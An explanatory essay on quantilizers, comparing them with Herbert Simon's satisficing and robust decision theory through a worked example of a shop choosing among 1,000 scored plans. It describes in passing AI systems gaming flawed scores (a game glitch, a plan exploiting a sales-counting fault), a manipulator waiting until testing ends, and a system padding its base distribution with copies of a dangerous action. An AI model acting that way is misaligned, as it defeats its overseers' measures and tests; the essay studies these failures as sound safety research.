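# Quantilizers compared with satisficing and robust decision theory

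## The problem, the terms and a worked example

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that picks at random from high-scoring actions instead of always taking the one with the highest score. It starts with a collection of actions that people have reason to trust as a whole, ranks them by score, and picks from a top slice, such as the best 10%. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 as an alternative to maximization, the standard rule of taking whatever scores best. She was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe.

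Quantilizers are closely related to two older bodies of work, on satisficing and robust decision theory. The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing in the 1950s, which means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it. Robust decision theory, developed in statistics, economics and operations research, is used to find choices that hold up even if an opponent, real or imagined, settles whatever the chooser doesn't know in the most damaging way. MIRI presented the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing, but its proof assumes an opponent, as robust decision theory does. The question is how much the quantilizer adds to either.

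### Why maximizing an incomplete score goes wrong

An action is anything the system can select, such as a chess move, an answer to a customer or a plan for the coming year. Since actions have uncertain results, decision theory usually compares them by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A plan with a one-in-four chance of earning 40 and a three-in-four chance of earning nothing has an expected value of 10.

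A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected value of a proxy score, U. Someone has to supply this score, which stands in for what people want from the system and may leave out things that matter. In Taylor's example, from the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a system has the task of winning money on the stock market, and a market crash along the way makes no difference to it.

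The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a reason to expect such omissions to do harm regularly. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, quotes his point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in play, an optimizing system will often push the others to extreme values. If changing an unscored variable raises the score even slightly, the maximizer changes it, and keeps changing it for as long as the score keeps rising, because nothing in the objective counts against the change. The paper gives the example of a system that makes screwdrivers. Extremely tiny ones may be cheaper and easier to produce, so a system with an imprecise definition of a screwdriver could end up making those.

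Greater skill makes this worse. Suppose a learner is trained on its score in a video game that has a glitch worth more points than normal play. A weak learner misses the glitch and keeps playing the game, while a strong one finds it and stops doing anything the programmers cared about. Taylor and colleagues conclude that improving a system can make it less likely to win in the way its makers intended.

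Modest goals help less than they seem to. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a system whose only task is to make ten paperclips. After making the tenth, it can still become more certain of the count by checking again, building better sensors, and so on without end. The goal has a maximum value, but each of these steps brings the expected value slightly closer to it, so a maximizer keeps going.

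Economists have a name for the general pattern. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it used to track once somebody puts pressure on it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates four forms of the law:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also means choosing the luckiest error in the score.
- **Causal:** someone raises the score by a route that never touches the goal.
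- **Extremal:** score and goal go together over the ordinary range and come apart at the far end. A paperclip factory's output is a fair guide to its worth to its owner until the output becomes enormous.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, or a process inside the system itself, exploits the score on purpose.

According to *Embedded Agency*, these tend to appear in roughly that order as optimization gets stronger, and the adversarial form is the hardest to detect early, partly because a manipulator has reason to wait until testing is over. So a score that worked well while the system was weak is poor evidence of how well it will work later.

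### Mild optimization, and the claim about satisficing

One response is to write a better score, and another is to accept that the score will have flaws and build a system that relies on it less. The second aim, which Taylor and colleagues call mild optimization, raises the problem of how to design systems that optimize no more than they have to. Taylor and colleagues want a system that does its job fairly well and fairly reliably, using plans that are clever but not the cleverest it could find.

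People already do this informally. Programmers limit how far ahead a computer chess player searches so that a human opponent has a chance. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a way to handle a goal ("challenge the player, but not too much") that is hard to write down. Engineers stop training a model early to keep it from fitting its training data too closely. Taylor and colleagues also observed in 2016 that many AI systems were mild because they lacked the resources and ability to be anything else. This protection weakens as systems improve.

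Mildness differs from caution about side effects. *Mild optimization*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a system told to paint one car pink. Its designers might add a penalty for disturbing anything else. But a system that drives the penalty as low as it can is still optimizing hard, and it will exploit any subtle flaw in the definition of "disturbing". The entry instead describes the goal as a system that paints the car and keeps the disturbance fairly low, without pursuing tiny further reductions.

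There is no agreed way to measure how hard a system is optimizing. Taylor and colleagues remark that, without such a measure, nobody knew how to penalize a system for optimizing too hard. Much of the quantilizer's appeal is that it provides a number for this, namely how much more likely the system is to choose a given action than a trusted source of actions is.

Bostrom had made a simpler proposal in *Superintelligence*. As Taylor and colleagues report, he suggested building agents to satisfice expected reward in Simon's sense, but acknowledged that the first good-enough plan an agent finds might be extreme. Taylor's alternative followed the next year. The forum's page on *Quantilization* dates her post with the central result to 28 September 2015. MIRI announced the full paper on 29 November, and it appeared among the workshop papers in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a collection from the Association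 for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In January 2016 Taylor published a second post, which recast the design as a defence against Goodhart's law.

The claim to be tested comes from MIRI's announcement, which calls quantilization "a formalization of the idea of 'satisficing,'" explained there as selecting actions that reach some minimal threshold of expected utility (utility is the decision theorist's word for the score). There is already some reason to doubt this, because a satisficer needs a threshold, a score that counts as enough, while a quantilizer is defined by a fraction and a trusted source of actions, with no required score. Even the best tenth of a poor list of actions may fall short of any threshold worth setting.

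MIRI's own argument for the design is also in some tension with the claim that quantilization is a "formalization" of satisficing. MIRI concedes in its announcement that maximizing can be a very good way to satisfice, since the highest-scoring action clears any threshold that an action can clear. But maximizing need not be a good way to quantilize. If so, "formalization" can mean at most that quantilizing is one of several ways to satisfice. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues introduced quantilization as an alternative to Bostrom's satisficing, which seems a more accurate description. Whether it is depends on what Simon meant by satisficing and on what the quantilizer's guarantee depends on.

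### A shop with 1,000 plans

We can compare the rules using a small numerical example, in which a shop uses an AI system to pick one of 1,000 plans for the coming season. Each plan's proxy score is its expected gain in recorded sales, in points.

| Number of plans | Proxy score of each | Chance of drawing one at random | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 400 | 10 | 40% | 4.00 |
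| 90 | 20 | 9% | 1.80 |
| 9 | 30 | 0.9% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.10 |

The last plan gets its 100 points by exploiting a fault in the way the shop counts sales. Perhaps the software adds every order and never subtracts cancellations, and the plan involves many cancelled orders. The system and the owner see a list of plans and scores, and nothing in it marks this plan as a cheat.

The random draw in the table comes from the base distribution γ, a trusted probability distribution over actions. Here it gives each plan the same probability, 1 in 1,000, and the average score of a draw is 6.17. In practice, γ might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them, as MIRI suggests. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes one way to get such a distribution by training a language model on human writing and prompting it to describe how a good person would do the task,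 but notes that the model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good.

Trusting γ means trusting its actions on average. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even though no particular apple is guaranteed to be. Maximizing is riskier because it doesn't pick at random. If rot happens to make an apple shine, someone who always takes the shiniest apple will get the rotten one every time.

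What the score omits is the hidden cost, c. For each plan,

true value = proxy score − hidden cost, or U(a) − c(a),

where c(a) is never negative. The score can flatter a plan but cannot underrate it. Real scores do sometimes underrate things, so this is a pessimistic simplification. If the counting fault produces all 100 points of the last plan and no real sales, its hidden cost is already 100 and its true value is zero, before anyone adds the annoyed suppliers or the trouble with the auditors.

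The owner does not know the hidden cost of any single plan. The only assumption is a hidden-cost budget, k, an upper limit on the average hidden cost of an action drawn from γ. The example stipulates that k is 1 for the shop. How anyone would determine k in practice is a fair question, which *Embedded Agency* raises as an objection to the whole approach.

If the average hidden cost over 1,000 equally likely plans is at most 1, the total is at most 1,000 points. That total could be spread evenly, with one point on every plan, or divided among the 500 plans that score nothing, with two points on each, or concentrated on a single plan. In general, a limit of k on the average allows an action a to have a hidden cost of up to k/γ(a), so the rarer an action is under the base distribution, the more hidden harm it can do. With the same limit of 1, a plan with a probability of one in a million could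 have a hidden cost of a million.

The maximizer takes the 100-point plan, with certainty. If the hidden cost lies evenly, the true value of that choice is 99. If all of it sits on the chosen plan, the true value is

100 − 1,000 = −900.

That is the maximizer's guaranteed value, which is the expected proxy score minus the worst expected hidden cost the budget allows. An owner who ignored the scores and drew a plan at random from γ would get at least 6.17 − 1 = 5.17 on average, wherever the hidden cost lay.

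The worst-case figure is so bad because the system always takes one particular plan, and the entire hidden cost of 1,000 could fall on that plan. Always taking one of the 30-point plans would give an even lower worst case, 30 − 1,000 = −970. The fault in the sales count doesn't cause this problem, but it makes the bad case likely. If the hidden cost all fell on one plan, and each plan was equally likely to carry it whatever its score, the 100-point plan would have an expected hidden cost of 1 and an expected true value of 99, and maximizing would be the best rule available. If instead there is a probability p that the full 1,000 falls on the top plan, and otherwise none of it does, that plan's expected true value is 100 − 1,000p. This drops below the random draw's 5.17 once p passes about 9.5%.

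The case against the maximizer therefore depends on whether high-scoring plans tend to have hidden harms. Russell's argument and the video-game glitch suggest that they often do, since a fault in the score can be what puts a plan at the top. A plan that scores 100 when no other scores above 30 should arouse suspicion for that reason alone. Someone with a reliable estimate of p could compare expected values in the usual way. The worst-case rules are for people who can't estimate p reliably or don't trust their estimate.

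Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have proposed similar-looking rules for making decisions under uncertainty, and three questions help to tell them apart. The first is what is unknown, which might be the probabilities, the payoffs, or which options exist. The second is who or what chooses the worst case. It could be a real competitor, indifferent nature, or an imaginary opponent that the theorist introduces for a proof. The timing of the opponent's move also matters, because an opponent who knows the rule but not the result of its random draw can do less damage than one who knows both. The third is what the rule guarantees, which might be a minimum average result, a minimum for every result, or that the search stops at a sensible time.

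The maximizer's designers treat the proxy score as a complete measure of a plan's worth, so the only uncertainty they recognize about that worth is ordinary chance. Nobody chooses a worst case. The maximizer guarantees the highest expected proxy score on the list, which is 100 in the shop example, but no minimum true value.

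## Quantilization and its guarantee

A quantilizer accepts a lower score than a maximizer in exchange for a guaranteed minimum average true value. Its designers choose a fraction q, above 0 and at most 1. The system keeps the highest-scoring actions, from the top down, until their combined probability under the base distribution γ reaches q, and then draws one of them in proportion to γ. In the shop, a 0.1-quantilizer keeps the top 100 plans and gives each a 1% chance, ten times its chance under γ. A 1-quantilizer keeps every plan, so it draws from γ itself. As q approaches 0, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer limited to actions that have some probability under γ.

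A quantilizer needs an extra rule when plans tie at the cutoff. A 0.05-quantilizer in the shop chooses from the top 50 plans, but 10 plans score 30 or more and the next 90 all score 20. Taylor's 2015 definition gives the 10 higher-scoring plans the full 2% each and divides the remaining 80% among the 90 tied plans in proportion to γ, about 0.9% each. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses the same rule. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) instead puts tied actions in an arbitrary order and takes them in that order until the slice is full. Under either rule, the expected score is 23.4 and no plan's chance exceeds 2%, so the choice of rule doesn't affect the guarantee.

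Some designs called quantilizers use a score threshold instead of a fraction. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward readings are wrong in some states. Its agent explores until it has visited every state, picks at random among those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. It does nearly as well as possible when only a small fraction of states are corrupt. But a fixed threshold doesn't limit how few options can qualify. In the shop, a threshold of 30 leaves ten plans, while a threshold of 50 leaves only the one that exploits the counting fault.

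### Why a top slice is the best choice

Taylor's central result starts from a limit on harm and derives the rule from it. Suppose nobody knows anything about the hidden cost c except that it is never negative. People can still demand that a rule's expected hidden cost be no more than 1/q times that of a random draw from γ, whatever c turns out to be. If p(a) is the probability that the rule takes action a, the demand is

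Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a), for every c with no negative values.

This looks like an endless list of conditions, one for each possible pattern of harm. In fact it comes down to one cap per action:

p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

The caps are sufficient because multiplying both sides of each one by c(a), which is never negative, preserves the inequality, and adding up over all actions then gives the original demand. They are also necessary, because a rule that exceeds the cap on an action a violates the demand when the hidden cost is 1 for that action and 0 for everything else. The rule's expected cost is then p(a), which is more than 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost, γ(a). For example, when q = 0.1, the cap on the shop's 100-point plan is 1%. If a rule takes that plan 5% of the time and only that plan does harm, the rule's expected harm is 50 times that of a random draw, while the demand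 permits at most 10 times.

The q-quantilizer has the highest expected score of any rule that respects the caps. If a rule gives some probability to a 10-point plan while a 20-point plan is still below its cap, moving a little probability from the worse plan to the better one raises the expected score and breaks no cap. The best rule therefore fills the highest-scoring action to its cap, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Each filled action gets γ(a)/q, so the total reaches 1 when the filled actions have a combined base probability of q, which makes this rule the q-quantilizer.

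According to MIRI's summary, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on γ, and the expected cost of relying on a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the costs are.

Many other methods keep a system close to a trusted one. A commenter on *Explained simply: quantilizers* points out that developers who train chatbots on human ratings already penalize the model for straying from its starting point, and argues that the important part of the work is Taylor's optimality theorem. The methods differ in how they measure distance from γ, and *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of measures. One is the logarithm of the largest ratio p(a)/γ(a), and subtracting a multiple of it from the score produces a quantilizer. Another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm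 of the ratio over the actions the rule takes. Subtracting λ times that average produces a rule in which p(a) is proportional to γ(a) × e^(U(a)/λ). With λ = 10, this rule would take the shop's 100-point plan about 90% of the time, 900 times its base probability. A larger λ would lower this probability, but no fixed λ caps the ratio for every possible set of scores.

### From a cap to a guaranteed value

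The cap limits how many times worse than γ a rule can be, which is little comfort if γ itself is bad. Taylor's January 2016 version adds the budget k. Here the proxy score is an estimate of the true value, and its error averages at most k across γ, counting overestimates and underestimates alike. An imaginary opponent then picks the true values that hurt the rule most. The opponent has no use for underestimates, which use up budget and improve the outcome, so all the errors are overestimates, or in other words hidden costs. The best rule is the one that maximizes

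expected proxy score − worst expected hidden cost within the budget.

The worst case is easy to find. A point of hidden cost on action a uses up γ(a) of the budget and costs the rule p(a) on average, so the opponent spends everything where p(a)/γ(a) is largest. The damage is k times that ratio, which is the cost multiplier (mathematicians will recognize a duality between norms). For a multiplier of at most 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the best expected score, as the last proof showed. So the best rule overall is a quantilizer for some q, and

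guaranteed value = expected score of the q-quantilizer − k/q.

Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which has a value of zero, so the agent acts only if some q gives a positive guaranteed value. The figures below use the shop's budget of k = 1.

| q | Plans kept | Expected proxy score | Worst expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 12.34 | 2 | 10.34 |
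| 0.1 | 100 | 21.7 | 10 | 11.7 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 23.4 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 37 | 100 | −63 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees more than twice as much as copying γ does. Adding a plan to the slice pulls the guaranteed value towards that plan's own score, so a plan is worth adding if it scores more than the current guaranteed value. The 20-point plans meet this condition, but the 10-point plans don't. In this sense a quantilizer with a known budget does have a threshold, which is 11.7 in the shop, but it follows from the scores, γ and k rather than from a choice by the owner.

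The best q is sensitive to the budget k. With k below 0.07, the owner should take the 100-point plan. The top 1% is best up to a budget of about 0.17, the top 10% up to 1.17, and the top half up to 6.17. Above that, doing nothing is best. Getting k wrong can greatly weaken the guarantee. For example, if the average hidden cost is really 3, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only −8.3, while the top half of the list would have guaranteed 6.34.

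The guarantee also holds only on average over the random draw. If one 20-point plan has the entire hidden cost of 1,000, the shop has a 1% chance of ending up with −980. The guarantee fails altogether if the opponent can wait for the draw and put all 1,000 points on whichever plan comes up.

### Why keep the most suspicious plan?

The quantilizer keeps the 100-point plan, even though it is the plan on the list most likely to be a cheat. In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Alex Altair (2023) asked why a quantilizer shouldn't draw from between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead, or take the action at the 99th.

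Under Taylor's assumptions, the opponent can put the hidden loss on any plan, so dropping the top one lowers the expected score without reducing the danger. Drawing from the other 99 plans in the slice lowers the guarantee from 11.7 to about 10.8. Always taking a single plan at the 99th percentile is far worse, since that plan could carry the full loss of 1,000.

But someone who thinks high scorers are especially likely to do hidden harm knows something that Taylor's assumptions leave out, and should use it. If the 100-point plan carries all the hidden cost, the 0.1-quantilizer averages 11.7 in true value, while the other 99 plans average 20.9. A reply to Altair agrees that the best rule can cut off the top if the score's accuracy falls quickly enough. It adds that anyone who knows how the errors are distributed can calculate the best percentile and take that action every time, though small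 mistakes about the distribution can change the answer a lot. Its writer was generally unhappy with the worst-case story and hoped people would look for alternatives. That seems fair given the shop example, where the most obvious warning sign on the list doesn't affect the rule.

### When the score also misses benefits

A proxy score can leave out good things as well as bad ones. Carey studied this case using the robust reward problem, a framework with a set of actions, an explicit reward (the proxy score), a set of possible implicit rewards (whatever the score leaves out), and a distribution of human demonstrations, which plays the role of γ. An action's true performance is the sum of its explicit and implicit rewards. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the implicit reward averages at least −k across them. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should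 still get it right when demonstrating the task.

Because k-adequacy concerns a plain average, benefits can offset harms. The opponent can now add unseen benefits to actions the rule neglects, which allows larger harms on the actions the rule favours.

How much this matters depends on how large the unseen benefits can be. If none exceeds b, quantilizing still has the best guarantee, which Carey shows to be

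expected score of the q-quantilizer − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

In the shop example with b = 1, the opponent can add one point to each of 999 plans and subtract 1,999 from the remaining one, and the average change is still −1. This lowers the 0.1-quantilizer's guaranteed value from 11.7 to 2.7. The best guarantee is now 9.34, from sampling the top half of the list. Once b exceeds 5.17, the shop can do no better than to copy γ.

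If unseen effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, imitation is the only rule with any guarantee. Every other rule takes some action more often than γ does and another less often. The opponent can assign a huge harm to the first action and a huge benefit to the second, in amounts that cancel out under γ. For example, a harm of a million on the 100-point plan and a benefit of a million on some zero-point plan leave the shop's average unchanged. But the 0.1-quantilizer loses 10,000 on average, because it draws the harmful plan 1% of the time and never draws the beneficial one.

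Carey's remaining case limits harms but not benefits. If no unseen harm exceeds L, the maximizer guarantees its score minus L, and imitation guarantees γ's average score minus k. The higher of these guarantees is better than that of any quantilizer in between. In the shop, maximizing would have the best guarantee if no plan could do more than 94.83 points of unseen harm. That condition fails if the counting fault makes all 100 of the top plan's points fake, because the plan then does 100 points of unseen harm.

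These results don't contradict Taylor's theorem, which uses a different budget. That budget counts the size of every error, whether harm or benefit, so the opponent can't offset a huge harm with a huge hidden benefit. The quantilizer therefore keeps its guarantee even if errors can go either way. But if large errors in both directions are common, Taylor's k has to be large, which makes the guarantee worthless.

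Taylor saw this difficulty in 2015. Ordinary human actions may have very large unforeseen effects, good and bad in roughly equal measure, just as a butterfly's wingbeat might start or prevent a storm. Copying γ preserves this balance, but a quantilizer may keep most of the expected harm and lose the benefit that offset it. MIRI's announcement lists this among the design's weaknesses. Suppose half the shop's plans do 50 points of unseen harm and the other half do 50 points of unseen good. The effects average out to zero, so an owner who copies γ loses nothing on average. But the harms alone average 25 points per draw, far above the 6.17 at which the quantilizer's best guarantee falls to zero.

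Carey replied in a February 2019 post that Taylor's assumption may still suit some tasks, provided that people can convey everything important through either the score or the demonstrations, doing slightly better than a human is enough, and the system does not make large unseen benefits rarer. Carey thought it was unclear whether any important task meets these conditions, and looked to experiments for an answer. Carey's own quantilizers beat maximizers on three simulated tasks, including some where they had no guarantee.

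### A base distribution that is safe and still useful

Taylor and colleagues saw the main problem as finding a γ from which a random draw is safe and whose top 1% will still probably solve the task. Either property is easy to get without the other. Random motor commands are a bad γ for a coffee-making robot, since almost all of them only make it twitch on the floor. Recordings of people steering the robot by joystick are much better. If those people succeed half the time, and the score ranks successes above failures, the top quarter of the recordings will all be successes.

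A quantilizer is unlikely to take a harmful action if γ gives that action a low enough probability. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to cure cancer and finds that it can lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. If γ gives that plan a probability of one in a billion, a 0.001-quantilizer takes it with probability at most one in a million, however well it scores.

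A quantilizer has trouble when useful actions are as rare in the base distribution as dangerous ones. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. If it imitates a person filling in the grid, it will nearly always get the answer wrong. This imitation is a safe base distribution, but correct grids are so rare in it that the quantilizer needs a tiny q to produce one.

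*Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) compares the probability that a draw from γ is catastrophic with the probability that it solves the task. If the probability of catastrophe is ε, a q-quantilizer's risk of catastrophe is at most ε/q. Suppose ε is one in a million and one draw in a thousand solves the task. Setting q to 0.001 then limits the risk to one in a thousand. But if only one draw in a billion solves the task, a q small enough to pick out the solutions gives a bound of 1,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Demski expected this second case to apply to a scheme for quantilizing over whole question-answering systems, because for every system with the right values there would be many equally coherent ones with the wrong values.

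*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes from the same trade-off that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. One reader replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't sample from a trusted distribution, not safer than the distribution itself. The reply is right, but it helps only with tasks that γ can nearly do already. A system can't cure cancer by sticking to what people usually do, because a cure would require an action that people almost never take.

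It also matters who controls γ. A reader of *Explained simply: quantilizers* asked whether a clever system could generate thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous action. This would work with the shop's γ, which treats every plan on the list equally. Adding 100 near-copies of the 100-point plan would give them, with the original, 101 of the 110 places in the top tenth. The reply was that the samples should come from a model of what trusted people do, which the system can't pad. But a very accurate model might predict a single action with near certainty. Every slice would then consist of that action, leaving the quantilizer nothing to choose from. One suggestion is to vary the imagined circumstances slightly, for instance by listing the options in a different order, and use the spread of predicted choices as γ.

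### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a short output?

The forum user itaibn0 argued in November 2021 that quantilizing amounts to limiting how much a maximizer can output. An output of n bits can specify one of 2ⁿ possibilities, and itaibn0 claimed that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does as well as a perfect maximizer that can output only n bits, give or take a fixed number of bits.

The argument has to show that a quantilizer and a maximizer limited to about n bits can each match the other. Suppose γ consists of random computer code. The best n-bit program then makes up roughly one part in 2ⁿ of γ, so a quantilizer with a q of about that size will do at least as well as that program. In the other direction, the maximizer can use a pseudo-random number generator to define a long list of draws from γ. About one draw in 2ⁿ belongs to the quantilizer's top slice, so the first such draw should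 appear within a few multiples of 2ⁿ entries, and a little over n bits are enough to give its position. People at MIRI had already considered controlling AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with that, so itaibn0 judged quantilizers a failure.

The equivalence seems right, but what it implies about safety depends on the base distribution γ. A system that uses two bits to choose among four samples of human behaviour can only select something a person might have done. The same limit is not reassuring when γ is random code, because there is no reason to trust even a typical sample. When γ reflects what people are likely to do, most of the system's safety and competence comes from γ.

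The argument shows how little the quantilizer adds to γ. The shop's best rule adds log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits of selection, and moving to the top 1% would double that to 6.6. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the obvious way to build a quantilizer is to draw about 1/q samples for each choice. The number of samples therefore grows much faster than the added selection, which grows with the logarithm of 1/q.

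A commenter on *Explained simply: quantilizers* describes how developers might do this with a language model they have trained and consider safe. They use samples to estimate the score that marks off the top slice, then discard outputs until one passes. A simpler method is best-of-n, which draws n samples and takes the highest-scoring. An action is at most ten times as likely to appear among ten draws as in one, so best-of-10 has a cost multiplier of at most 10, like the 0.1-quantilizer. In the shop, best-of-10 has an expected score of about 18.2 and a guaranteed value of about 8.2. The quantilizer's 21.7 and 11.7 are better, as the theorem requires, but best-of-10 is still better than copying γ.

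### Choosing q

If k is known, the formula for the guaranteed value determines q, but usually nobody knows k. Jeremy Gillen made this objection in January 2023, noting that people know neither the hidden cost nor how much of it would be too much. He proposed using machine learning to get the number.

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a trained model's average error on new cases from the same source as its training cases. The simplest way to get one is to keep some cases out of training, measure the model's error on them, and add a margin for chance. If the model supplies the proxy score and the cases come from γ, the bound can serve as k. A bound on the average distance between the proxy score and the true value gives exactly Taylor's quantilizer. In Gillen's own version, the system learns probabilities for each action's possible true values, and the bound is on how well those probabilities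 fit. The best rule is then sometimes a quantilizer and sometimes a rule that also drops the highest-scoring actions because their estimates are too uncertain, much as Altair had in mind.

Helpfully, the system optimizes harder as the evidence for its score improves. If better data let the shop's owner lower k from 1 to 0.1, the best slice would shrink from the top 10% to the top 1%, and the guaranteed value would rise from 11.7 to 27.

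However, the available bounds can be very loose. Gillen mentions a bound of about 16% on the error of a program that reads handwritten digits, when its actual error is about 1.8%. A shop owner whose bound was nine times too high would set k at 9 and do nothing. The method is also restricted to outcomes that people can judge, because somebody must know the true value of the held-out cases.

Rare harms are even harder to estimate. Suppose one of the shop's plans carries the entire hidden cost of 1,000, and the owner investigates 100 plans chosen at random. Nine times out of ten, the owner will miss the bad plan and find no hidden cost. An owner who then set k close to zero would take the 100-point plan. A proper margin for sampling error would prevent this, but calculating one requires some limit on how large or how variable the hidden cost can be. The quantilizer was appealing partly because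 it needed no such limit.

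## Simon's satisficing and aspiration levels

Herbert Simon objected to standard economic theory's picture of the chooser as someone who knows every option, can work out what each would lead to, and can rank all the results. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that there was no evidence that people do these calculations in situations of any complexity. He was looking for rules that a mind with limited information and computing power could follow, not for protection against a faulty score, and he thought such rules might also help in designing computers.

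### Good enough, one option at a time

Simon's main simplification was to give payoffs only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard only prices over $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon called this boundary the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

An obvious objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, so a rational seller shouldn't treat them alike. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers in hand, because offers can arrive one at a time and each needs an answer before the next. Two values may also be a fair approximation when extra money matters less and less. (In an appendix, Simon calculates the best price to hold out for when the seller knows the odds of future offers, but few sellers know those.)

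Under the resulting rule, the chooser first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, and then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie within that set. Simon thought chess players do something like this. A player has in mind some positions that are clearly won, picks a move that might lead to one, and checks the opponent's replies. If a reply spoils the plan, the player tries another move. Sixteen moves in the middle of a game can go about 10²⁴ ways, but when Simon tried this method on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

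Simon's rule is stricter than the satisficing in MIRI's announcement, which requires only that an action's expected utility reach a threshold. A plan with a one-in-four chance of a utility of 40, and otherwise zero, has an expected utility of 10, so it meets a threshold of 10. It fails Simon's rule at the same threshold because one possible outcome is zero.

Simon's test therefore gives some protection against bad luck, and in chess against an opponent, but only for outcomes the chooser has thought of and can judge correctly. Simon supposed that people may know how good each outcome would be without knowing which actions lead to it. The shop's owner, by contrast, knows every plan's score but not what the score leaves out. If the owner counted every hidden cost the budget allows as a possible outcome, any plan could lose 1,000 points, and none would pass at an aspiration level above −900.

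Simon listed maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is best, alongside maximizing expected value as one of the "classical" rules that require too much of the chooser. He did not present satisficing as a form of maximin. A maximin chooser has to find the best of all the worst cases, while a satisficer can stop at the first option that meets the aspiration level.

A person who plans to stop at the first acceptable option may not find one. Simon proposed that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Although he called this a "vague principle", falling levels mean that a search eventually succeeds, and rising levels reduce the number of options that count as good enough until the choice is nearly unique.

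People can also respond to failure by looking for new options. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't calculate. They disliked that choice and tried to invent others that depended less on the event, although the problem didn't allow it. Simon offered this only as crude evidence, but it suggests that human satisficers have some caution that a threshold alone doesn't provide.

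### A creature looking for food

In a companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon worked out how little a creature needs to know in order to stay alive. The creature needs only food, which lies at a few of the branch points in an enormous maze. Its chances depend on four numbers:

- p, the proportion of branch points that have food
- d, the number of paths leading onward from each branch point
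- v, the number of moves ahead that the creature can see
- H, the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves

The creature wanders at random until it sees food and then goes straight there. Each move brings dᵛ new points into view at the edge of its vision. Food at that distance takes v moves to reach, so the creature has to spot some within its first H − v moves. Any one point is empty with probability 1 − p, and the creature starves only if all the new points are empty:

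probability of starving = (1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ).

In Simon's example, one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, the creature sees three moves ahead, and H − v is 100. Each move reveals 1,000 new points, so the creature sees 100,000 points in time to reach them, and these contain ten meals on average. Simon put the chance that they contain none at about one in 10,000, though a more exact calculation gives about one in 22,000. A creature that couldn't see ahead would visit only 100 points and have about a 1% chance of finding a meal. If the creature could see four moves ahead, its risk of starving would fall below one in 10⁴⁰. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also illustrates how much vision and direct movement matter when food is rare.

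Simon's creature survives without comparing routes. In a line quoted in Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017), Simon wrote that it has "neither the senses nor the wits to discover an 'optimal' path". It doesn't need an optimal path, because it gains nothing by eating more than enough.

The formula gives a numerical guarantee, but only against chance. It multiplies the same 1 − p for every point, which assumes that the food is scattered independently. If all the food were in one distant corner of the maze, p would be the same, but a creature that started elsewhere would starve. This could happen without an opponent, since real food often grows in clumps, and an opponent would certainly arrange it.

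Simon's p and Taylor's budget k are both averages, but Simon assumes the food is placed at random, while Taylor lets an opponent decide where the hidden cost falls. In the shop example, there would be no reason to quantilize if chance alone decided which plan carried the hidden cost.

Simon also turned the model into a short story, which he included in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. A man named Hugo lives alone in a castle of windowless rooms, some of them with a meal laid out, and can see five or six rooms ahead through glass doors. He spends about three hours a day finding food and eats whatever he finds. Because life in the castle is easy, his aspirations rise. One day he walks past a table with rye bread to look for French bread, and he later develops a taste for ripe olives. His searches get longer, but at first they only take up time he would otherwise spend idle.

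### Testing whether people stop at a level

Simon relied on common experience. Satisficing is hard to test properly because a person's final choice doesn't reveal which options they looked at. Caplin, Dean and Martin (*Search and Satisficing*, 2011) dealt with this by paying people to show their provisional choices while they searched.

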